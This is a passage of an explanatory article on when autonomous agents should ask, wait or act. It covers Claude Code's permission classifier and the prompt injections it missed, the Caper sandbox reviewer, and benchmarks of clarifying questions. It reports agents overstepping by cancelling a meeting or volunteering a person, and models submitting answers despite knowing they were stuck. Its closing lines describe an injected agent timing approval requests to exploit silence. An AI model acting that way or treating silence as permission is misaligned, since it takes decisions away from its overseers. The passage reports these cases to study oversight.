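Anthropic built the classifier, sells the product and published most of the favorable figures, though it brought in outsiders for some tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Anthropic says the 7% should not be read as the miss rate in ordinary use.

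Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the results but wants more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

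In October, an independent study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode on two collections of coding tasks that contained hidden or easily overlooked dangers. In one collection, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. In the other, where the danger lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. These are rates of harm per task, so they can't be compared with the miss rates in the table. The experiment used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so it tests auto mode's design more than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

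The same paper proposes Caper, a system meant to supply the missing facts. Caper runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records what changed, and gives that record to a model that decides whether to keep or undo the result. Replacing the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper, while keeping the same agent and reviewing model, reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks in the first collection and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second.

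Giving the reviewing model a record of effects also reduced false blocks. Each dangerous task in the second collection had a harmless twin with the same request and command. A reviewing model that had the full conversation but no record of effects blocked 61.8% of the twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the record.

Caper covers only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that has left the sandbox. It could first run the weekend's merges on a local copy of the customer database, where a reviewer would at least see which records disappeared. But if the database belongs to an outside service that the agent reaches through a connector, each merge takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

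## When an agent should ask: weighing interruption, delay and error

An agent may lack a fact that no permission check can supply, such as which of a customer's two billing addresses is right. It can guess, search the company's other records, or ask the sales manager. If the guess is wrong, somebody has to repair the damage. A search takes time and money and may find nothing. Asking interrupts the manager, and the task may stall until the manager replies.

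Decision theory compares such options by their *expected loss*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. If the agent is 80% sure of the newer address, and a wrong one would take 30 minutes to sort out, guessing has an expected loss of 6 minutes. Asking is better if the combined loss from the interruption and the delay is smaller. The agent has to estimate these probabilities and losses.

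### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out an early version of this comparison for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or create an appointment. It then did nothing, asked them, or filled in the appointment.

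LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value by comparing the probability that the user wanted an appointment with two thresholds. Suppose an unwanted appointment wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, a missed one wastes 5 minutes and a question takes 1 minute. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability is below 20%, act if it is above 90%, and ask in between. If an unwanted appointment wasted 100 minutes, the program should act only above 99%.

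The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the threshold for acting should be lower.

Horvitz's main contribution was to treat asking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. But the user of his LookOut system was at the screen, reading the relevant message, and could answer within seconds. If they ignored the question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the user could still open the calendar with a click. A background agent usually has to wait much longer for an answer and may be unable to continue its task without one.

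Many later systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Value of Information* that this rule ignores what is at stake. They calculate how good the agent's best action would be after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, and subtract how good its best action would be without asking. The difference is the *value of information*, and the agent asks only if it outweighs the burden of asking. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value, however unsure the agent is.

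Tests of the value-of-information method covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. One test mixed low and high stakes by awarding 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. When each question deducted 0.01 points, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the method applies a fixed penalty to each question and has no separate term for a reply that takes hours.

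### When the reply may come late

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) dropped the assumption that a person will answer a question promptly, or at all. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. One of Friday's jobs was to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but took an average of five minutes to reply at a desk and an hour on a handheld device. Users took about two days to answer questions about giving a talk.

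The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while it waited for a reply that never came. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. As a result, one Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake, and another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

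The researchers solved this by planning the whole sequence in advance, including what to do if no reply came. They wrote H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include steps that allow more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. To value a strategy, they considered each moment when somebody might make the decision. They took the expected quality of a decision made then, subtracted a penalty for having waited that long, and weighted the result by the probability of a decision at that moment.

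The agent should stop waiting and make the decision itself when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own.

If an agent was right to start waiting for a reply, it is right to continue indefinitely, as long as each hour of delay does the same harm and the user's chance of replying stays constant. If that chance is 10% an hour, the expected further wait is always 10 hours, whether the agent has already waited for one hour or thirty. It makes sense for the agent to stop waiting and decide for itself if each hour of delay does more harm than the last, as happens near a deadline. It can also make sense if the chance of a reply drops, for example because the user has probably gone to bed.

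High stakes don't always favor asking, either. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, Friday at first planned to ask the user in more situations. Beyond a certain point it planned to ask in fewer, because the risk of getting no reply was too great. Harmful delays can therefore lead an agent to decide alone, even when it decides badly.

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily in the second half of 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the new planner replaced the learned rules, the agents never repeated their earlier serious mistakes. This is encouraging evidence from daily use, but the researchers were among the users, and they did not run the two versions side by side.

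### How long to search before asking

Today's agents can often look for an answer themselves instead of asking the user. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) include this option in a mathematical model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Their paper is mainly about several agents that share one person, but it starts with a single task that lacks one piece of information.

The model divides time into periods. In each period, the agent can search the records once or do one unit of independent work. It can also send the user a question. While it waits for a reply, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

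Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the answer is in the records, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The bottom is the probability that the first k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they miss it. Each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chances fall quickly:

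| Failed searches so far | Chance that the answer is in the records | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

When the agent has finished its independent work and can only search or wait for the user, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy needs just two thresholds, both expressed as a number of failed searches. One sets when to send the question, and the other sets when to stop searching while the question waits.

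Their example assigns a penalty of 1 to each period of delay, 1 to the user's time to answer and 0.1 to each search. The user is available in half of all periods, so the average wait is two periods. Once the agent has sent its question, a successful search avoids a total penalty of 3 by saving the user's time and the remaining wait. Another search is therefore worthwhile if 3 times its chance of success is more than 0.1. This product is 0.13 after four failed searches and 0.07 after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure.

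Before the agent asks, a successful search also avoids the penalty for interrupting the user. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three. If it is 60, the agent should search six times before asking, which is longer than it would search with a question already waiting.

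An agent should search harder for an answer before sending a message that wakes the manager at 3 a.m. than before adding a question to a list the manager will read anyway.

### Why unfinished work favors asking early

An agent often has more reason to ask quickly when it has other work to do, because the user can answer while the agent works.

Suppose the agent has six periods of independent work left and the answer isn't in the records. The user has a 0.1 probability of being available in each period, so a reply takes ten periods on average. If the agent does the work first and then asks, it will finish after an average of 6 + 10 = 16 periods.

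If the agent asks at once, there is a 47% chance that the user answers during the six periods of work, and the task then ends when the work does. In the other 53% of cases, the agent finishes the work and waits another ten periods on average. The expected finish is 6 + 0.53 × 10, or about 11.3 periods. In general, with x periods of work and availability a, the expected finish is x + (1 − a)^x / a.

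Asking at once saves 4.7 periods here, and it doesn't interrupt the user any more than asking later, because the agent needs the answer either way. The saving is smaller when replies come sooner, falling to about two periods if the user is available in half of all periods. If the agent has plenty of work that doesn't depend on the answer, the saving approaches the full average wait.

The choice is closer when a search might make the question unnecessary. Wang and colleagues compare two agents that differ only in whether one unit of work remains. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search would show whether they do. The search carries a penalty of 0.1, while a period of delay, an interruption and the user's time to answer each carry a penalty of 1. The user is again available half the time.

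Under these assumptions, the agent with no work left should search first, for an expected loss of 3.1 rather than 3.3. The agent with work left should ask first (3.55 rather than 3.60), because it can work while waiting for a reply but not while searching. These differences are small, but the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75% with the extra unit of work. An agent that asks more questions therefore isn't necessarily making worse use of the user's time.

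The second agent's choice also depends on whether it can withdraw its question. In some products, an agent stops looking for the answer once it has asked the user. Under that restriction, the agent in the example should search before asking, even though it has work left. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, the option to withdraw a question lowered the total penalty in every setting they examined.

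In the customer database, the agent should check early for conflicts that only the manager can resolve, send those questions on Friday evening, and then merge the pairs whose details agree. If it merges those pairs first, it may not ask until Saturday, when the manager is harder to reach. The model only predicts that early questions help, whereas Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing on working agents.

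### What the model takes for granted

A real weekend would break several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes the user is equally likely to be available in every period, but the sales manager might look at their phone at nine on Friday evening and then not until Monday. A question sent at eight on Friday would then save far more time than the formula suggests, and one sent at midnight would save no more than one sent on Sunday. The model also allows only one answer per period, but people tend to answer several questions in one sitting.

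The agent in the model knows how likely the answer is to be in the records, how good its searches are and how often the user is available. A real agent would have to estimate these. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of moderate errors in simulations with four tasks sharing one person. With correct estimates, their method performed an average of 0.10% worse than the best possible policy. With these errors, the average gap rose to at most 0.74%, although one case reached about 10%. This suggests rough estimates are usually good enough if the model's other assumptions hold.

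The model also assumes that every answer from the user or the records is correct. But the manager may misread the question, or the latest invoice may carry an old address. In a case study with procurement documents, an OpenAI model recognized all 91 sets of documents that contained the missing requirement and rejected all 276 that didn't. However, Wang and colleagues attribute this result to how they designed the documents and don't treat it as a general test.

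The model's most important omissions for a background agent are guessing and lasting harm. In the model, the agent never acts without the answer, so the worst outcome is a long, expensive delay.

### Guesses that someone can correct

Guessing is often sensible if the user can easily correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that takes such corrections into account. REVOIR uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to simulate how they would respond to a question or to a finished answer. It then compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now, including what the agent would learn from a correction, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

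The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, both when the agent's answer was final and when a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method in the comparison.

The simulated users replied as soon as the agent answered, which makes a mistake much easier to correct than it would be in an unattended run. If the agent picks a billing address on Friday night, the manager may not see the choice until Monday. That is fine if the agent has noted its choice and nobody uses the address before then. But if the company sends invoices automatically on Sunday, changing the address on Monday won't recall them. A guess also becomes harder to correct as the agent builds more work on it. The agent should therefore consider when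 someone will notice a mistake, as well as whether the software can undo it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

When an agent deletes a record that has no backup, no later correction can limit the loss. Suppose staff would need 50 hours to reconstruct the record. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the record is worthless, deleting it has an expected loss of 30 minutes of staff time, the same as if the agent were certain to choose the wrong billing address in the earlier example. Asking the manager would be worthwhile even if it took 20 minutes of their time.

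Overconfidence also does more damage when an action is irreversible. If the agent believes it is 99% sure but is right only 95% of the time, the expected loss from deleting the record is 150 minutes, not 30. The same error about a billing address raises the expected loss from a guess from about 20 seconds to 90 seconds. An agent therefore has reason to ask before an irreversible action even when its own estimate narrowly favors going ahead.

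Small risks also add up over a long run. If the agent makes 300 deletions, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one such loss is about 26%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem mathematically. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, can ask a mentor for help, and tries to maximize the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

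But they also prove that the agent can safely learn the mentor's way of deciding by asking for help, if it is simple enough for an algorithm to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The share of decisions on which the agent needs to ask then falls toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for environments in which an action can permanently change what is possible later, provided the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

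These proofs suggest that a new agent should ask about nearly every irreversible action, and ask less often only as it learns which cases are alike. They describe what happens over a very long series of decisions, so they don't show that an agent could learn a company's deletion policy in one weekend.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a customer's discount expires on Saturday and the agent waits until Monday for the manager's answer, the customer loses the discount. The agent has to weigh that permanent loss against the one it might cause by acting, and a strict rule of never acting without an answer may lead to the worse of the two.

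Often the agent can avoid the choice between asking and acting by taking a milder action. When LookOut couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Friday could postpone a meeting to give its user more time to reply before anyone canceled it. Archiving a leftover customer record instead of deleting it also leaves the final decision open.

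Weighing expected harms and benefits can't determine what an agent is authorized to do. Scerri and colleagues let users prohibit particular actions outright, and some users barred the agent, Friday, from moving meetings to lunchtime. Friday's planner then looked for the best strategy among those that remained. If moving a meeting to lunchtime had only carried a high penalty, a large enough benefit could still have outweighed it.

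## When a question still helps, and when models ask

The mathematical models in the previous section treat a late answer mainly as a delay, but if the agent guesses in the meantime, much of its work may be wrong by the time an answer comes. In 2026, several research groups measured how quickly answers lose value and whether AI models ask for them in time.

### Tasks with something missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI). A language model split each complete instruction into pieces of information, estimated how much each piece mattered and whether an agent could guess it, then deleted one or two. A deleted piece could be the *goal* (what to produce), a *constraint* (a rule or threshold), an *input* (where to find the data) or *context* (background knowledge such as company jargon). One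 original task was to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version kept both file names but left out the calculation.

Deleting words doesn't always create a real gap, so the researchers ran agents on each shortened task several times. They classed a gap as critical if every attempt failed, and as benign if the agents reliably worked out the missing information.

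They report *pass@3*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. This measure is generous, because a user who assigns a task overnight usually gets one attempt. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@3 of 78%.

Asking questions raised the models' average scores on three benchmarks, but didn't fully make up for incomplete instructions. On MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use outside services, the models averaged 96% with complete instructions, 44% with incomplete ones, and 73% with incomplete ones when they could ask a simulated user questions. The corresponding averages were 66%, 30% and 37% on TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks at a fictional software company, and 91%, 73% and 79% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software.

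Vague wording hurt performance more than missing details did. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of the tasks, compared with 30% when they deleted the details. An agent may ask about a detail that is obviously missing, but a vague phrase can give it enough to make a confident wrong guess.

### What a late answer is worth

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* uses 84 of these tasks to isolate the effect of timing. In its main experiment, the researchers sent the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," and the agents couldn't ask questions. The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, some runs had the information from the start and others never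 received it. The experiment took more than 6,000 runs with four models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

The table gives pass@3 as a fraction, so 0.78 means 78%.

| Benchmark and missing information | From the start | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
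| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

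The value of clarification declines most sharply for goals on MCP-Atlas. Learning the goal at the 10% point was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it at 70% made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data in a format for a spreadsheet, and without guidance the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An early message fixed this. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

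Information about missing inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some inputs itself, for instance by listing the tables in a database. Gulati and colleagues conclude that it stays useful until about halfway, though the advantage by then was small, at 0.36 against 0.33.

These results come from small samples and short tasks. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas rest on 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.39 is a fall from 14 successes to 7. The tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message arrived after the first or second action, and the 30% message after the sixth at the latest. This doesn't show that an agent on a ten-hour run has an hour to ask about the goal. The amount of work that already depends on the agent's guess is probably a better guide to when to ask than the percentage of the run completed.

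On SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint that arrived 90% of the way through a run still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and late goals and inputs also helped. These results contradict the researchers' claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The clearest support for that claim is the late input on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.25 against 0.33 for never asking, a difference of about two results out of 28.

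Timing may matter more on SWE-Bench Pro than the table suggests, because some of its tasks were so short that all five messages arrived after the first action. On TheAgentCompany, the agents usually failed even with complete instructions, so clarification could do little to help.

Late answers also wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed run would not have included rose from 0% when the answer came at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point. That share is an upper limit on the waste, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

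### Asking first or asking along the way

An agent that asks its own questions has to notice what is missing, word the question well and use the reply. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software projects adapted from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client.

In one version, the agent inspected the project files, asked its questions, and then wrote the software without further contact. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it asked first and 26% when it alternated. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%.

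This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time can ask everything at the start. The researchers suggest that agents that alternate confuse old assumptions with new answers. In a separate quiz, the alternating agents explained the client's requirements less accurately. Another possibility is that a dedicated phase for questions makes an agent look for gaps it would otherwise miss. Both models are inexpensive, so a stronger model might handle alternating better.

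In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of large projects without asking any questions and 75% when it had the full requirements. Asking first recovered about 62% of that difference. Li, Wang and colleagues also examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers. When clients added requirements after the first request, an average of 69% of those additions appeared in the first quarter of the conversation.

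### Gaps that only the work reveals

An agent can't ask some questions at the start because it doesn't yet know there is anything to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed the 300 tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* around this problem. Half are software repairs and half are database queries. Each task contains three to five *blockers*, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can neither find nor guess. For example, a request might ask for "overcrowded" schools when neither the request nor the database defines overcrowding.

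Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 11% of the blockers when it could read only the descriptions of the database tasks, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

The benchmark penalizes both needless and missing questions. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a real blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that it asks about. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

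Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest has 100% precision and 20% recall, for a score of 33%. The score doesn't measure how long an answer takes or how much harm a wrong guess would do, so it covers only part of the decision described in the previous section.

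In the original tests, four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The OpenAI models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

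Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The leaderboard's figures for some older models differ from the paper's, so it is safer to compare models within the leaderboard. However, the test's instructions tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something themselves, which an ordinary user may not think to say.

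### How often models ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 for each of three models, in which the agents could decide whether to ask. The instructions warned the models that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None asked early enough to get the full benefit that the timing experiment found for clarifying goals.

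Every task lacked something, so the researchers' description of GPT-5.2 as an over-clarifier is questionable. Its questions didn't seem to help much, though, since it succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking less is better.

These percentages also vary with the tasks. On a larger set of incomplete tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On software repairs, Claude's rate dropped to 11%.

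A sentence about the user can also change how often a model asks. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they described the user as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. The average question was more useful in the second case, but the overall improvement from asking fell from 26 to 17 percentage points.

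The three models in the 300 sessions are now about a year old. In October, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 74 computer tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and often left things out. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

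Three of these nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, solve 59% to 65% of the tasks on HiL-Bench, where the instructions tell them to seek help. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a model may be able to ask good questions and still seldom do so when a request looks complete. Forcing a question isn't enough to fix this, since GPT-6 Astra did not recover its lost success when Li, Cao and colleagues required it to ask one.

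Models that do ask tend to stop too soon. In the Upwork study, agents typically stopped asking when only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements had been fully disclosed, even though their instructions were to clarify the important details. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, the best model asked about only 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Adding a separate phase for questions raised this share and the success rate, but also produced more needless questions.

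Asking too many questions can lower an agent's success rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), average success on airline and retail tasks rose from about 15% to over 21% as the agent was allowed to ask more questions, then leveled off or fell. This is probably because redundant exchanges clutter the text the model works from.

### Training models to ask

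Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found.

Without the bonus, a question is worth asking under this scheme if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a blocker. A developer whose users dislike interruptions could raise that threshold by increasing the penalty.

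After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about recognizing missing information, but the experiments covered only two kinds of work and used a simulated colleague who always answered.

Training seems to improve models' questions more easily than their decisions about whether to keep asking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training raised a measure of how much information the questions recovered by about 50 points when the number of questions was fixed and the simulated user was patient. Trained models that could choose when to stop asked too few questions.

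*CLEAT* (2026) proposes a training signal closer to the value of information. The method starts from one point in a task, runs several continuations in which the agent asks and several in which it proceeds without asking, and compares the outcomes. It rewards a question only if asking improves the outcome.

Developers can also build a system around the model to filter questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes one that first searches broadly for possible questions, then discards the unnecessary ones. In tests on four coding agents, with a limit of five questions, this system balanced missed and needless questions better than leaving the decision to the model.

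### Which questions belong before departure

The evidence favors settling the goal while the user is still there. A wrong goal can spoil all the work built on it, and current models can't be relied on to ask about it unprompted. A product can make them ask by including a short phase for questions before the run starts.

That phase should come after a first look at the material. Claude Opus 4.6 found few of the blockers when it had only the task description, and the agents in the Upwork study could inspect the project files before they asked. In the customer database, the agent could spend a few minutes on Friday reading records without changing any. It might notice that many records share a company name but have different addresses, and ask the sales manager whether those are duplicates or branches. If it waits until Saturday to ask, it may already have merged dozens of branches.

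Later questions should be about things the agent discovers during the work, such as two conflicting billing addresses on the 212th pair. That answer affects only one customer, so it can wait until Monday. If a late answer changes something more basic, Li, Wang and colleagues recommend that the agent update its written requirements, plan and checks so that none of them still contains the old assumption.

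If the manager leaves with the words "Don't bother me this weekend," the agent may hold back useful questions along with trivial ones. It would be safer to say when a message is justified, for example when the agent is unsure whether two records belong to the same firm.

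## What happens when nobody answers

Suppose the agent asks the sales manager on Friday evening whether it may delete the leftover customer records, and no reply comes. The agent can wait indefinitely, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, take a *default action* after a deadline, ask someone else, or end the run. A run may need several of these responses, because a wrong move would do more harm on some questions than on others.

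### Waiting for as long as it takes

OpenAI says that when a ChatGPT scheduled task reaches an action that needs approval, such as sending a message, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Claude's scheduled tasks now work similarly. Anthropic says that if an action matches a rule that requires a person's approval, or if the permission classifier has blocked too many actions, a prompt appears in the run's session and "waits until someone answers it". The user can answer by opening the run from the task's page.

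The rule was the opposite in spring 2026, when an earlier version of the same manual page, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, stated that these runs had no approval prompts and that Claude could make changes through any included connector without asking. Runs didn't get stuck overnight waiting for permission, but nobody had a chance to refuse an action.

Waiting is safe if nothing gets worse in the meantime. A waiting task can miss a deadline, and it can also hold up other work. *Richard* (Chen, 2026) describes a prototype voice assistant that hands longer jobs to a background agent and allows at most 12 unfinished tasks. If tasks waiting for an answer count toward that limit, 12 of them would stop the user from starting anything new. Claude usually opens a new session each time a trigger fires, so a nightly task that gets stuck on Monday could hit the same obstacle on Tuesday and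 leave the user a second prompt.

The user may also not realize that anything is waiting. If an event-triggered task stops responding, OpenAI advises users to look for a paused task or a pending approval. ChatGPT may also pause a task that is inactive or whose chat the user has archived or deleted. OpenAI doesn't say how long a task must be inactive or whether leaving results unread counts as inactivity, so users can't rely on automatic pausing to stop a daily report they no longer read. Until it stops, the task can keep using their allowance, even on days when it posts no update.

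### Continuing with independent work

Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026) describes a platform for agents that work across servers, computers and phones. An agent can send a question and do other work while it waits for an answer. It might fetch a customer's history while a request for confirmation is open, but any action that requires consent has to wait. Each question has a time limit, and an expired question, a lost connection or a cancellation does not count as approval.

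This rule is safe only if the other work is independent. Suppose the agent asks whether companies with the same name at different addresses are branches, and meanwhile merges the pairs whose addresses match. If the manager replies that some branches share a building, a few of those merges were wrong. The agent can limit the damage by noting which assumption each merge relied on and keeping a copy of both original records.

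Independent work also runs out, and then the agent needs another rule.

### Deadlines and default actions

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for the messages that people and agents exchange when they share work. One kind of message, a "whisper", contains a short question, a list of possible answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, a company's question-answering bot asks the human resources team whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as leave for a biological child. The team can choose yes, no or "needs case by case". If nobody answers by 5 p.m., the bot uses the default, "needs case by case".

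That default is safe because it doesn't promise the employee anything. Choosing a default is harder in another of their examples, where a customer with two open orders asks to cancel one and doesn't say which. Cancelling the more likely one would be a poor default, since the warehouse might not be able to restore it. Leaving both orders open and writing back to the customer is better, unless one of them is about to ship. CHAP gives developers a place to specify a default, but they still have to choose a harmless one. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how well such defaults work in practice.

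Including the default in the question also saves the user effort. A manager who agrees with "I'll archive these unless you tell me otherwise" doesn't need to reply.

The deadline should depend on when waiting starts to do harm. Suppose the company sends invoices automatically at 8 p.m. on Sunday, and the agent needs up to an hour to correct the billing addresses. The agent can wait for an answer until 7 p.m. To give a second person six hours to reply, it should contact them by 1 p.m. A much shorter deadline would needlessly make the agent decide alone, as the five-minute limit did in Electric Elves.

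### What silence can authorize

When someone probably hasn't seen a question, their silence is very weak evidence of what they want. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager would approve the deletions, and a 20% chance that they see the request before the deadline. If they see it, they always reply when they object, but only half the time when they approve. If the deadline passes without a reply, the probability that they would approve rises only from 90% to 91%. If they had a 95% chance of seeing the request, it would rise to 99%.

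But even 99% confidence isn't permission. The manager may want the records deleted but still want to check the list first, and the company may require a named person to take responsibility for deletions. An agent that treats silence as approval also gets more freedom when nobody is paying attention. An attacker who hijacked it through prompt injection could exploit this by having it ask for approval at 3 a.m. with a one-hour deadline.

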